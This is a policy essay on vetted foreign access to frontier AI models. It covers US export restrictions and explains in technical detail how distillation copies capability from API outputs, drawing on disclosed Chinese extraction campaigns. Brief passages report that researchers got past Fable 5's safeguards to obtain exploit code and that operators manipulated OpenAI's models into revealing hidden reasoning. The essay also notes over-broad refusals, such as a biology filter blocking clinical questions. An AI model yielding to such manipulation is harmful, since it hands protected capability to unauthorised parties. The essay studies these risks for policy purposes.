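Anthropic initially withheld Mythos Preview from the public. In April 2026 it gave the model to about 50 organisations under Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software before similar models spread. By June they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) then announced about 150 more members in more than 15 countries, each of which had to meet security requirements before getting access. Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack on their code could affect over 100 million people. According to the Financial Times, as relayed in Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners*,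 the countries include close American allies such as Britain, Australia and Japan, and also India.

In the 2 June announcement, Anthropic wrote that general release would need highly robust safeguards that it had not yet developed. It released Fable 5 a week later.

By October, access no longer depended on being chosen for Glasswing. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers for which users can apply:

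| Tier | Work allowed | Who can apply | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests and writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 |

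Applicants prove their identity and describe their security work. Those who want Red Team Access also need background checks, organisation-controlled devices and evidence of a genuine testing team. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for the top tier. Anthropic keeps customers' data by default to watch for misuse. Approved users may work only on their own organisation's systems unless they get separate permission to serve clients. Anthropic prohibits extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data in all tiers.

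Anthropic has also started to supply results without access to the model. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run Mythos in the background and return only a specific result, such as a suggested patch, so the customer can't prompt the model to write an attack. This may give a state that mainly wants to secure its own hospitals and power stations most of the benefit with much less of the risk.

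OpenAI's programme grew in a similar way but began with models that were already public. In April 2026 it added tiers to Trusted Access for Cyber, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Users in the highest tier could get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version with fewer restrictions, after some partners had complained that earlier models refused legitimate requests. In an example from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber*, the standard model declined to write an attack for a known flaw and offered a scanner to detect vulnerable systems, while the model with trusted access wrote a working demonstration. The terms in OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* bar approved organisations from extending this access to their customers. OpenAI says the programme, since renamed Daybreak, weighs an applicant's identity, intended use and ability to strengthen security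 more broadly.

Vetting works better for companies than for states. Anthropic's rules let a government's own red team apply for the middle tier if it names its leader and confirms that someone with authority over the target systems approves each test. A provider can check that such a team is real, but it's much harder to check what the government will do with what the team learns. A flaw in widely used software stays exploitable until someone repairs it, even after the account closes, so vetted access can leave a recipient with retained capability without any transfer of model weights.

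### The American restriction on foreign access

Access through a provider's computers also depends on the provider's government. The 2026 cut-off of foreign users began on 12 June, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before any foreign person could use either model. The order applied worldwide, including to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirmed the order the same day, and a congressional letter to the Commerce Secretary, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), also described the licence requirement. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

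Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. A provider in an access deal would face the same problem if it wanted to cut off one state. Unless it can identify that state's users, its threat to end access also threatens its other customers.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that all eight other models it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. The company had an obvious interest in that finding, but if it's right, the government withdrew a frontier model over a skill that was already widely available. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique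 more than 99% of the time, but it also raises more false alarms in routine programming.

The government lifted the restriction in two steps. A letter of 26 June let named trusted partners use Mythos 5 without a licence. This included the partners' foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced in a post that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day.

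Foreign organisations had to wait longer for Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic released the next generation on 1 September, two months after the formal controls ended. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 at release, while the company coordinated with the government on admitting others at home and abroad.

The release of GPT-5.6 shows that a government can restrict access to a model without issuing an order. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the model to a small group of partners at the US government's request and gave the government their names. It released the model generally on 9 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). A White House official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) disputed that the administration had given any clearance, saying that companies don't need it.

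The legal basis for the June order is doubtful. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a user sees only the model's answers, not its weights or source code. The government might cite the risk of distillation, but the essay finds that argument strained under the existing rules. A state that promises revocable access by treaty would do better to write the power to withdraw it into law first.

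### What removal costs in each domain

Withholding weapons knowledge makes a model almost no less useful for most office work, teaching and administration. The loss is small even in some scientific computing. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, while Mythos 5.2, the same model with looser safeguards, scored 75.3%.

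Medicine was affected more at first because Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. An older model would probably have checked the health ministry's prescriptions in the earlier example. In August Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to exempt harmless uses, and it reports that this cut the number of biology questions diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. Most of the original disruption to clinics therefore came from an imprecise filter rather than any real overlap between clinical work and weapons.

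Drug development is different, because virology, toxicology and molecular design remain blocked for ordinary users. Anthropic reports that nearly half of the proteins Mythos 5.1 designed bound to their targets in laboratory tests, compared with a typical 10–15%. A country with a pharmaceutical industry would want that ability, but its scientists would need vetted access to get it. Without that access, the system diverts them to a fallback model, so how much they lose depends on how capable that model is. Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% on a protein-design test with its safeguards off, against 85.1% for Mythos 5.2. If the fallback model is that close, the restriction does little to hinder researchers but also withholds little capability.

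Safeguards limit a model most in cybersecurity, but they also affect ordinary programming. On the programming test Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%, so the safeguards prevented the model from solving about one in twelve of the tasks it could otherwise solve. These scores came after Anthropic had relaxed the safeguards. Fable 5.1 may look for vulnerabilities but not write exploits, and Anthropic expected the change to cause about 60% fewer interruptions per session in its coding tool. A ministry can use the model to build its own software, but its security team can't use it for a full penetration test, because the system still diverts those requests.

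It is also easier to let users find vulnerabilities but not exploit them within a single product than across all available models. Open-weight models can already write some exploits, as GLM-5.3 did for Firefox, so one model's refusal to write them withholds less than it would if that model were the only one available.

Building stronger AI probably overlaps with legitimate work even more than hacking does. A filter that checks only one request at a time will often fail to distinguish training code for a hospital's small model from training code for a frontier model.

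## What a model learns from another model's outputs

A filter can block forbidden requests, but the recipient can store every answer that gets past it. With enough of these answers, the recipient can train its own model, which will keep working after the provider closes the account. This is called distillation. The stronger model is the teacher, and the model trained on its outputs is the student. API access keeps capability with the provider only to the extent that distillation works poorly.

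Most distillation is routine. In 2015, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues described it as a way of transferring what a large model had learned to a smaller one, and developers still use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. By 2023, academic teams were fine-tuning small chatbots such as Alpaca and Vicuna on text from other models. Models trained this way now also learn from long chains of reasoning and records of whole tasks, so those early chatbots are a poor guide to what distillation can do today.

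### Copying probabilities and copying text

A language model writes one token at a time. At each position, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and then picks one. Suppose a teacher model is checking a prescription and has written "This combination raises the risk of". It might give "bleeding" a probability of 70%, "stroke" 20% and "falls" 10%, while the student model gives them 40%, 20% and 40%.

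A developer who can see the teacher's probabilities can compare the two lists directly. The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If p(a) is the teacher's probability for token a, and q(a) is the student's, the divergence is

KL = Σ p(a) · ln[p(a) / q(a)],

summed over all tokens. It is zero when the lists match. In the example it is 0.7 · ln(0.7/0.4) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.2) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.25. Training adjusts the student's weights slightly to reduce this number and repeats the step over millions or billions of tokens. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, use the loss −Σ p(a) · ln q(a). It differs from the divergence only by a term that depends on the teacher alone, so reducing one reduces the other.

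An API customer usually gets only the text, because many closed-model APIs don't expose the probabilities, as *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) notes. If the teacher wrote "bleeding", the student trains to predict that word, using the next-token loss

loss = −ln q("bleeding") = −ln 0.4 ≈ 0.92.

This is the loss developers use to train on human writing, with the teacher's text in place of the human's. On this one example, the student lowers its loss by raising its probability for "bleeding" toward 100%, which is higher than the teacher's. But over many answers the teacher writes "stroke" about a fifth of the time, so the adjustments average out to move the student toward the teacher's probabilities. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) formally derives that the next-token loss is the divergence loss with one sampled token in place of the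 whole list.

Text therefore carries the same information as the probabilities, but more slowly, because a single answer doesn't show that the teacher gave "stroke" a higher probability than "falls". Busbridge and colleagues list this information about the relative likelihood of the wrong answers among several proposed explanations for why distillation works.

To distil through an API, a developer collects prompts that cover the skills it wants, sends them to the teacher model and stores the answers. It then discards answers that fail a check and fine-tunes the student model on the rest. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that such datasets have contained about a million prompts, and that finding good prompts is now often the hardest part.

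### Four uses of a stronger model

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, describes four ways a developer can use another company's model at different stages of training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict enormous amounts of general text. In post-training, the developer fine-tunes the model on good solutions and then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success.

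The broadest use of a model's outputs is as synthetic data. Public text is finite, so developers have models write new scenarios, tasks and worked examples, which they can add at any stage of training.

Reasoning traces are more valuable per word. A trace is the step-by-step working that a model writes before its answer, so it shows the student how to reach a solution. Many American developers hide their models' traces for this reason, and Lambert thinks that the outputs would be very hard to train on without them. Some developers show customers a short summary instead. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that students trained on such summaries from commercial frontier models still gained a meaningful amount of capability. Full traces would probably have taught them more, but a provider can't assume that showing only summaries removes the risk.

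A developer can also use the teacher to clean a training set by flagging duplicates, junk and subtle errors in reasoning. The student doesn't have to train on anything the teacher wrote, and the requests look much like an office's requests to check its documents.

Finally, the teacher can grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. A short program can check a sum, but CNAS argues that the grader has to be highly capable if the task is to convert a large software project to another programming language without breaking any feature. Lambert doubts that Chinese companies use the strongest American models this way at scale, because the grading would cost too much and the results are messy.

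### What students gained in controlled experiments

The best-known results come from DeepSeek, which distilled its own model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company generated 800,000 samples with its R1 reasoning model and fine-tuned smaller open models on them, with no reinforcement learning afterward. The scores below are for the fine-tuned models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. AIME is a competition for strong American school pupils, MATH-500 is a set of easier competition problems, and GPQA Diamond is the science test that CAISI also used.

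| Model | Weights | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 671 billion, 37 billion active per token | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest Qwen student reached about nine-tenths of the teacher's AIME score, and the smallest reached little more than a third. A 70-billion-weight student from Meta's Llama family scored 70.0%, below the Qwen student half its size, so the model family a recipient starts from matters as well as the model's size.

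To test whether the 32-billion-weight model needed a teacher, DeepSeek also trained the same base model by reinforcement learning alone for more than 10,000 steps. It scored 47.0% on AIME, 26 points below the distilled version. But reinforcement learning without a teacher's examples raised the score of DeepSeek's own, much larger base model from 15.6% to 77.9%. A recipient with a large base model and the compute to train it this way seems to need a teacher much less than one limited to small models.

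*Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of teaching a student model while keeping the student, the teacher and the problems the same. The student had 4 billion weights and the teacher had 30 billion. The student trained on about 17,000 mathematics problems and was tested on four competition exams.

| Method | What it needs from the teacher | Average score | Gain in points |
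|---|---|---|---|
| No training | Nothing | 15.6% | – |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers | Text | 17.3% | 1.7 |
| Scoring the student's own answers token by token | Probabilities | 32.8% | 17.2 |
| Marking the student's own answers against written criteria | Text | 45.9% | 30.2 |
| The teacher itself | – | 56.5% | – |

In the marking method, the teacher solves each problem four times and the student attempts it eight times. The teacher compares the two sets and writes 4 to 12 criteria, each with a weight from 1 to 5. One criterion might be whether a solution factorizes an expression correctly. The teacher then marks every attempt against the criteria. The share of weighted points an attempt earns becomes its reward in reinforcement learning, so an attempt that earns 17 of 22 points gets a reward of 0.77.

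The first two methods, with gains of 1.7 and 17.2 points, differ in two respects. The second uses the teacher's probabilities, and it also corrects what the student wrote instead of showing it what the teacher wrote. The marking method corrects the student too, and it did better with text alone. So correcting the student's own work probably matters more than seeing the probabilities, and a text-only API, which hides them, gives less protection than the gap between the first two methods suggests. Hong and colleagues estimate that the whole marking procedure costs only about $1,500 in API fees.

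The teacher's probabilities were also a poor guide to whether an answer was right. Given one correct and one incorrect answer from the student, the marks ranked the correct one higher about 90% of the time, while the teacher's probabilities did so only 35% of the time, worse than chance. Hong and colleagues suggest that the probabilities favoured fluent but flawed reasoning over correct reasoning in an unfamiliar style.

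These gains came with the student's long-reasoning mode switched off. With OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the teacher, the marking method added 21 to 41 points on the four exams with that mode off, but only 5 to 9 points with it on. Before training, the student already scored 70% on AIME 2024 with long reasoning, more than the 65% it reached without long reasoning after training. Much of the larger gain may therefore have been ability the student already had.

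### An experiment with access switched on and off

In *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026), a student model could choose when to send questions in ordinary language to a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The student, a Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion weights, worked on long tasks such as shopping online, coding and building web pages. One of its questions was whether a page's product cards should use a grid or a staggered layout.

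When the student succeeded after asking for advice, the researchers kept the full record. The student later tried the same task without the adviser. A second copy of the student, which could see the record of the earlier success, scored each token of the new attempt, and training moved the student toward tokens that this copy rated more likely. The adviser never supplied probabilities or took an action itself.

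The researchers then tested each student with and without the adviser. This is close to an ideal way to separate the capability a student has while using the adviser from the capability it retains afterward.

| Student | With adviser | Without adviser | Lost on removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 55.1% | 45.3% | 9.8 points |
| Trained to ask, but not to absorb the advice | 62.4% | 47.5% | 14.9 points |
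| Trained to ask and to absorb the advice | 61.4% | 59.8% | 1.6 points |

The two trained student models performed almost identically while they had access, so a provider that watched only their performance could not have told which would keep its ability after the account closed.

Access to the adviser accounts for only about 5.6 points of the 14.5-point gain, because reinforcement learning without an adviser brought the student to 54.2%. The adviser itself scored 80.7%, so most of the gap between it and the student remained. The skills carried over to tasks outside the training set, with gains of 4.9 points on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and 5.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering. Luo and colleagues used only one adviser and no student above 9 billion weights, so the method may work better or worse at the scale of a national programme.

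### Narrow skills, broad knowledge and reliability

Distillation transfers some abilities much better than others. DeepSeek's smallest student, a model small enough for a phone, learned a way of working through competition mathematics but much less science than GPT-4o, OpenAI's flagship of May 2024. It scored 28.9% on AIME, a mathematics competition, three times GPT-4o's 9.3%. On GPQA, a test of science questions, it scored only 33.8%, compared with 49.9% for GPT-4o and 25% for guessing.

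The GPT-5.2 experiment had a similar result. Hong and colleagues trained the student separately on about 20,000 science problems, and its GPQA score rose by less than a point without long reasoning and by 1.5 points with it. The teacher scored 78.7%, so the student still had a lot to learn. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) adds that OpenAI's "mini" models, which it treats as distilled from larger ones, often do worse on tasks that need a lot of factual recall.

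A student model probably learns methods more easily than facts because the same method recurs across many examples. Thousands of worked solutions all show how to set up an equation and check the result, while a rare drug interaction may appear in one answer or in none. Even if it appears, a small student has less capacity to store it.

Suppose each of the forty hospitals in the earlier example has the model process 500 letters and prescriptions a day, at 1,000 tokens each. Together they produce 20 million tokens a day, or 4 billion in 200 days, which is about the amount Epoch AI thinks is enough to distil DeepSeek-R1. A student model trained on that archive would probably draft referral letters well, and the ministry could keep it. But it would be much less safe at checking prescriptions, because the dangerous drug combinations that matter most might never have appeared in the archive.

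Reliability over long tasks is also hard to copy from demonstrations. *SODA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) identifies two weaknesses in fine-tuning a student model on a teacher's text. The student sees only good answers, so it never learns which of its own habits to avoid. It also practises continuing the teacher's text, but in use it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes.

*Teaching Agents in Their Own Style* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) describes how errors compound in agents that operate a web browser. A small error takes the student to a page that the teacher never visited. The student has no example to follow there, so it is more likely to err again. In a classic analysis from 2011, the expected number of bad steps from imitation can grow with the square of the number of steps in the task. For a 20-step task with a 1% error rate per step, the upper bound is 0.01 × 20²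 = 4 bad steps, compared with 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 if errors didn't compound.

A teacher can reduce this problem by correcting the student's own failures. Ishmam and Marino had the teacher find the first wrong step in a failed attempt and rewrite everything from there in the student's style. Their students did 5.5 to 10.7 percentage points better than students trained with the comparison methods, which included imitation and ordinary reinforcement learning. So reliability can transfer too, but this requires repeated access to the teacher while the student trains, rather than just an archive of old answers.

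*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) argues that a distilled model can approach its teacher's benchmark scores without gaining the teacher's ability to recover from errors. A provider that judged a recipient's progress by public benchmarks could therefore overestimate how much capability had leaked. In hacking, a distilled model might do well on short exercises but fail in a long intrusion. GLM-5.2 showed roughly this pattern in AISI's tests, although nobody has shown that distillation was the cause.

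### How much compute distillation saves

Busbridge and colleagues trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion weights to find out when distillation beats ordinary training on the same amount of compute. Distillation does better only if the teacher already exists or has other uses, and only up to a certain amount of compute, which is higher for larger students. With enough data and compute, ordinary training does just as well. An API customer's teacher already exists, because the provider has paid for it, and a recipient short of chips is likely to be below the compute limit. But the experiment measured how well models predict text, and its students saw the teacher's full probabilities, so its thresholds don't apply directly to skills learned through an API.

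In April 2026, Epoch AI examined whether companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute could keep up. It concluded that distillation might reduce the compute needed to train commercial models several-fold across a broad range of abilities, and "weakly" guessed that this would narrow a tenfold gap without closing it. If distillation cut the compute needed to a quarter, a recipient with a tenth of the leader's compute could train as though it had four-tenths.

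The evidence for that estimate is thin, as Epoch AI acknowledges. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size with one-sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. GPT-5-mini is probably several times smaller than GPT-5, yet people comparing their answers side by side preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time. These people may not have asked many questions hard enough to separate the two models. The savings are larger for narrow skills. Epoch AI found that Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs showed a severalfold saving in pre-training compute on GPQA and a saving of multiple orders of magnitude on MATH.

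Lambert argued in August 2026 that the effect of distillation is shrinking. In Lambert's account, distillation is mostly useful for fine-tuning, where it gives a model its first reasoning habits. Reinforcement learning now supplies more of the final performance, and a developer that has finished fine-tuning still has much work to do before its model is close to GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. The main exception is a company entering a new field. For example, American labs are far ahead on CritPt, a physics benchmark, and a first set of their models' solutions could give a follower a start.

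In a June 2026 blog post, beren, a developer at the AI company Zyphra, went further and called the effect oversold. Reinforcement learning uses a model's own attempts, so losing access to American models wouldn't stop it. Human experts could write the starting examples, as they already do for Western labs, at a higher price. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) gives this view some support. Microsoft trained that model without distillation from other companies' models, and it scored 97.0% on AIME 2025 and roughly matched Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro. But few recipients have Microsoft's money and chips, and Microsoft AI describes inherited intelligence as "faster to acquire". Under an access deal, a recipient may therefore reach a dangerous capability sooner with a teacher model, even if it could eventually do without one.

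CNAS thinks the effect is large. It argues that Chinese companies in a fiercely competitive market would not keep running the large distillation campaigns that American developers reported in 2026 unless they paid off. It also cites Chinese researchers who describe a reliance on shortcuts, and notes that China's industry for supplying expert-written training data is less developed. The commercial argument is weaker than it looks, because distillation is cheap enough to be worth buying even if the effect is small. At $10 per million tokens, for example, 4 billion tokens would cost $40,000, and a company would pay that for a modest improvement.

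These estimates conflict less than they seem to, because Lambert and beren have in mind companies that already run large reinforcement learning programmes and gain a limited amount from a teacher model. Most states that would accept an access deal have no such programme, and DeepSeek's results suggest that small models gain the most from a teacher. But these states can also distil from open-weight models, whose full reasoning and output probabilities they can see. An access deal therefore leaks only what the provider's model can teach beyond what open-weight models already can.

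Withholding the newest model may do little to reduce how much capability leaks through model outputs. Busbridge and colleagues found that a student model trained on a stronger teacher's outputs can turn out worse, because those outputs become too hard for it to imitate. Lambert reports that open projects have struggled to use the strongest models as teachers, and that a smaller model often works better. A provider that shares a model behind the frontier for safety could therefore be sharing one of the better teachers.

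### Why nobody has run the decisive experiment

To measure the effect properly, someone would have to train the same large model twice, with the same compute and data except for a frontier model's outputs, which only one run would include. The difference in capability between the two models would show how much the outputs added. Training both versions to the same level of capability would show how much time the outputs saved, which is the research acceleration a negotiator wants to know about.

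CNAS explains that outside analysts can't do this because they don't have access to a Chinese developer's base model, its private training data, or the distilled data that American companies hold in fragments on different servers. The training runs would also cost hundreds of millions of dollars today and, by Epoch AI's projection, more than $1 billion by 2027. Developers that distil have most of the inputs, but they have little reason to publish a result that would embarrass them or reveal their methods.

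It would also be hard to keep other models' outputs out of the control run. Reasoning traces from existing models are now all over the internet, and beren doubts that even Microsoft removed all of them from its training data. If both runs included some of a teacher's outputs, the experiment would underestimate what distillation adds.

Chinese models come closer to American ones on science, mathematics and software tests than on abstract puzzles. This may be because the first group of skills is easier to distil, or because companies with few chips concentrate on the skills that customers pay for. CNAS points out that nobody can tell the two explanations apart without the missing data.

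CNAS therefore recommends smaller controlled experiments, which could at least provide reference points for different methods and model sizes. But the effect may change with scale, and the largest student in the experiments above had 70 billion weights, about a tenth as many as DeepSeek-R1. The effect may also change with the task. Using a frontier model to grade problems that take 10,000 tokens to solve probably has a very different effect from using it to grade problems that take 10 million.

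## Large-scale copying through paid access and the attempts to stop it

Chinese companies have distilled American models on a far larger scale than any published experiment. American developers disclosed much of this in 2026 and reported how many requests each company had made. These counts leave out any requests the developers didn't detect, and the developers have a commercial interest in making the problem look serious. The counts are still the best evidence of what customers can extract from a model whose weights never leave the provider's computers.

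### What American developers disclosed

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave the first detailed figures in February. The company attributed more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to three Chinese developers, which had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts because Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. MiniMax made over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot 3.4 million and DeepSeek 150,000. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

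Later counts were much higher. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a June letter to US lawmakers in which Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges over about six weeks to operators affiliated with Alibaba. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) put Alibaba's total for May to July at over 151 million. DeepSeek, which had looked like a minor user in February, made 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days of July, about 80 times its earlier total.

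OpenAI and Google disclosed less. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from 30 September, describes an attempt to extract its models' normally hidden reasoning. The operators began in early July and obtained the reasoning by manipulating the models, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or breaching its databases. According to CNAS, Google documented a single campaign of more than 100,000 prompts, also aimed at reasoning, but did not name the company behind it.

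In a joint advisory in September, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), went further. They named six Chinese companies and described distillation as the core of those companies' development strategy. Some of the details need caution. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out seven months after R1. They also write that Moonshot took significant amounts of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 was on sale for three days in June and again from 1 July, and Kimi K3 was out by 22 July, so Moonshot had less than four weeks to collect the data. If the agencies are right, Moonshot probably used the data late in training, which fits Lambert's view that distillation mostly helps with fine-tuning.

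Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai, targeted a specific dangerous skill, hacking. Anthropic says that before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu had another American developer's best model solve hacking challenges and had Claude Opus 4.6 grade the answers. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China cites an American developer's September finding that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier. Nobody has measured how much of that skill came from distillation.

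Evidence from the Chinese side is harder to find. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had GPT-4o mini translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to train a Qwen model with 72 billion weights. In the documents reviewed, the Chinese government encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but it doesn't tell companies to distil American models. The review shows that distillation is common and that Chinese researchers discuss it openly, but it can't show how much the leading companies gained, because a university project with 10,750 examples is much smaller than Alibaba's campaign.

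### How many tokens the companies took

Anthropic counted exchanges but not tokens. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert estimated that the 16.4 million February exchanges by MiniMax and Moonshot came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens. Lambert got these totals by assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, so they are not independent evidence of how long the exchanges were.

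For comparison, Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens of data to fine-tune R1. The table applies Lambert's assumption to each company.

| Company | Period or disclosure | Exchanges | Estimated tokens | Multiple of R1's 6.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February disclosure | 150,000 | 1.5–3.8 billion | 0.2–0.6 |
| Moonshot | February disclosure | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion | 5–13 |
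| MiniMax | February disclosure | 13 million | 130–325 billion | 20–51 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days, March–April | 400,000 | 4–10 billion | 0.6–1.6 |
| Zhipu | 17 days, June–July | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion | 5–13 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days, July | 12.1 million | 121–303 billion | 19–47 |
| Moonshot | May–July | 23 million | 230–575 billion | 36–90 |
| Alibaba | May–July | 151 million | 1.5–3.8 trillion | 236–590 |

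The February figures do not support CNAS's statement in June that the volume, even divided among the three companies, would exceed R1's fine-tuning data "by orders of magnitude". An equal division gives each company 50 to 133 billion tokens, which is 8 to 21 times R1's data, or about one order of magnitude. The actual division was very unequal. DeepSeek's share was smaller than R1's data, and even MiniMax's was less than 100 times as large, the minimum for "orders" in the plural. The September figures support the phrase, but only for Alibaba.

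These multiples depend on the assumed length of an exchange. The American agencies mention only "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges", which could mean as few as 1,000 tokens per exchange. At that length, MiniMax's total would be 13 billion tokens, only twice R1's data. Counting examples instead of tokens avoids this problem. DeepSeek fine-tuned its student models on 800,000 samples from R1. MiniMax collected about 16 times that many exchanges, and DeepSeek's February total was less than a fifth of 800,000.

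A collected token is also less useful than a token in a finished training set, because developers discard much of what they collect. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean reasoning it had already collected, so those tokens added few new examples. Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, and many of those requests must have been routine. But fine-tuning sets have grown since R1. Lambert's team used 20 billion tokens for Olmo 3 and would consider 200 billion reasonable, so MiniMax's collection was about the size of a large modern set.

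Lambert judged DeepSeek's February use negligible. Sokhansanj, a legal commentator, later used the same figure to question how much distillation matters, since DeepSeek was among China's strongest developers. The July count of 860,000 exchanges a day weakens that argument, because on Lambert's assumption DeepSeek would have collected more than R1's 6.4 billion tokens within a day. But the July campaign can't explain DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came out in April. DeepSeek either got within eight months of the frontier with little help from Claude, or had help that Anthropic didn't detect or that came from other companies' models.

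### The defences and what they cost honest users

Identity checks are the most familiar defence. Anthropic has strengthened verification for educational, security research and start-up accounts, which distillers had exploited most often. It can also demand identification from accounts that seem to resell Claude or operate from an unsupported country, and it bans those that fail the check. Honest students and small companies therefore have to hand over more documents, and some may lose access because they can't produce them.

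Uren doubts that such checks will stop much distillation. Students, programmers and hobbyists in China buy access to American models on a grey market, often for 70% to 90% less than the official price. Their spending keeps that market going whether or not AI companies also use it.

Identity checks would do even less to prevent distillation in an access deal. The health ministry in the earlier example would not need a false name, because the provider has agreed to serve it. The provider would at least know which government to hold responsible.

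Providers also look for suspicious patterns in the requests. The February campaigns averaged about 690 exchanges per account. One of the ministry's hospitals would reach that number in less than two days, so the number of requests from one account reveals little. Anthropic uses classifiers to look for very similar requests from many accounts, all focused on the same valuable skill. When it identifies a campaign, it blocks the requests and bans the accounts. OpenAI bans whole networks of linked accounts, thousands or even tens of thousands in a week, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese news report.

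Copying is hard to detect because honest customers do many of the same things. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, points out that every common distillation method has benign uses, such as asking a model to grade answers or to explain a solution step by step. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a Chinese account of Anthropic's October disclosures, reports that the company's newest classifier wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of cases. If that rate applied to every request, the ministry's forty hospitals, which send 20,000 requests a day, would have up to 20 blocked daily. The hospitals would also be charged for those requests, because Anthropic resumed charging for blocked requests on 24 September to make repeated attempts expensive.

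Hiding a model's reasoning makes its answers less useful for training another model. Anthropic trained one student model on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summaries of it. The first scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests the ability to fix software faults, and the second scored 71.8%, as 许 reports. OpenAI found a similar difference on hacking tests, according to 新智元. How much of the gain the summaries prevented depends on the student's score before training. If it started at 60%, for example, the summaries would still have given it more than half of the gain. Hiding the reasoning also makes it harder for honest users to check the model's work. A pharmacist who wants to know why the model approved a prescription sees only a summary, which may leave out the step where it went wrong.

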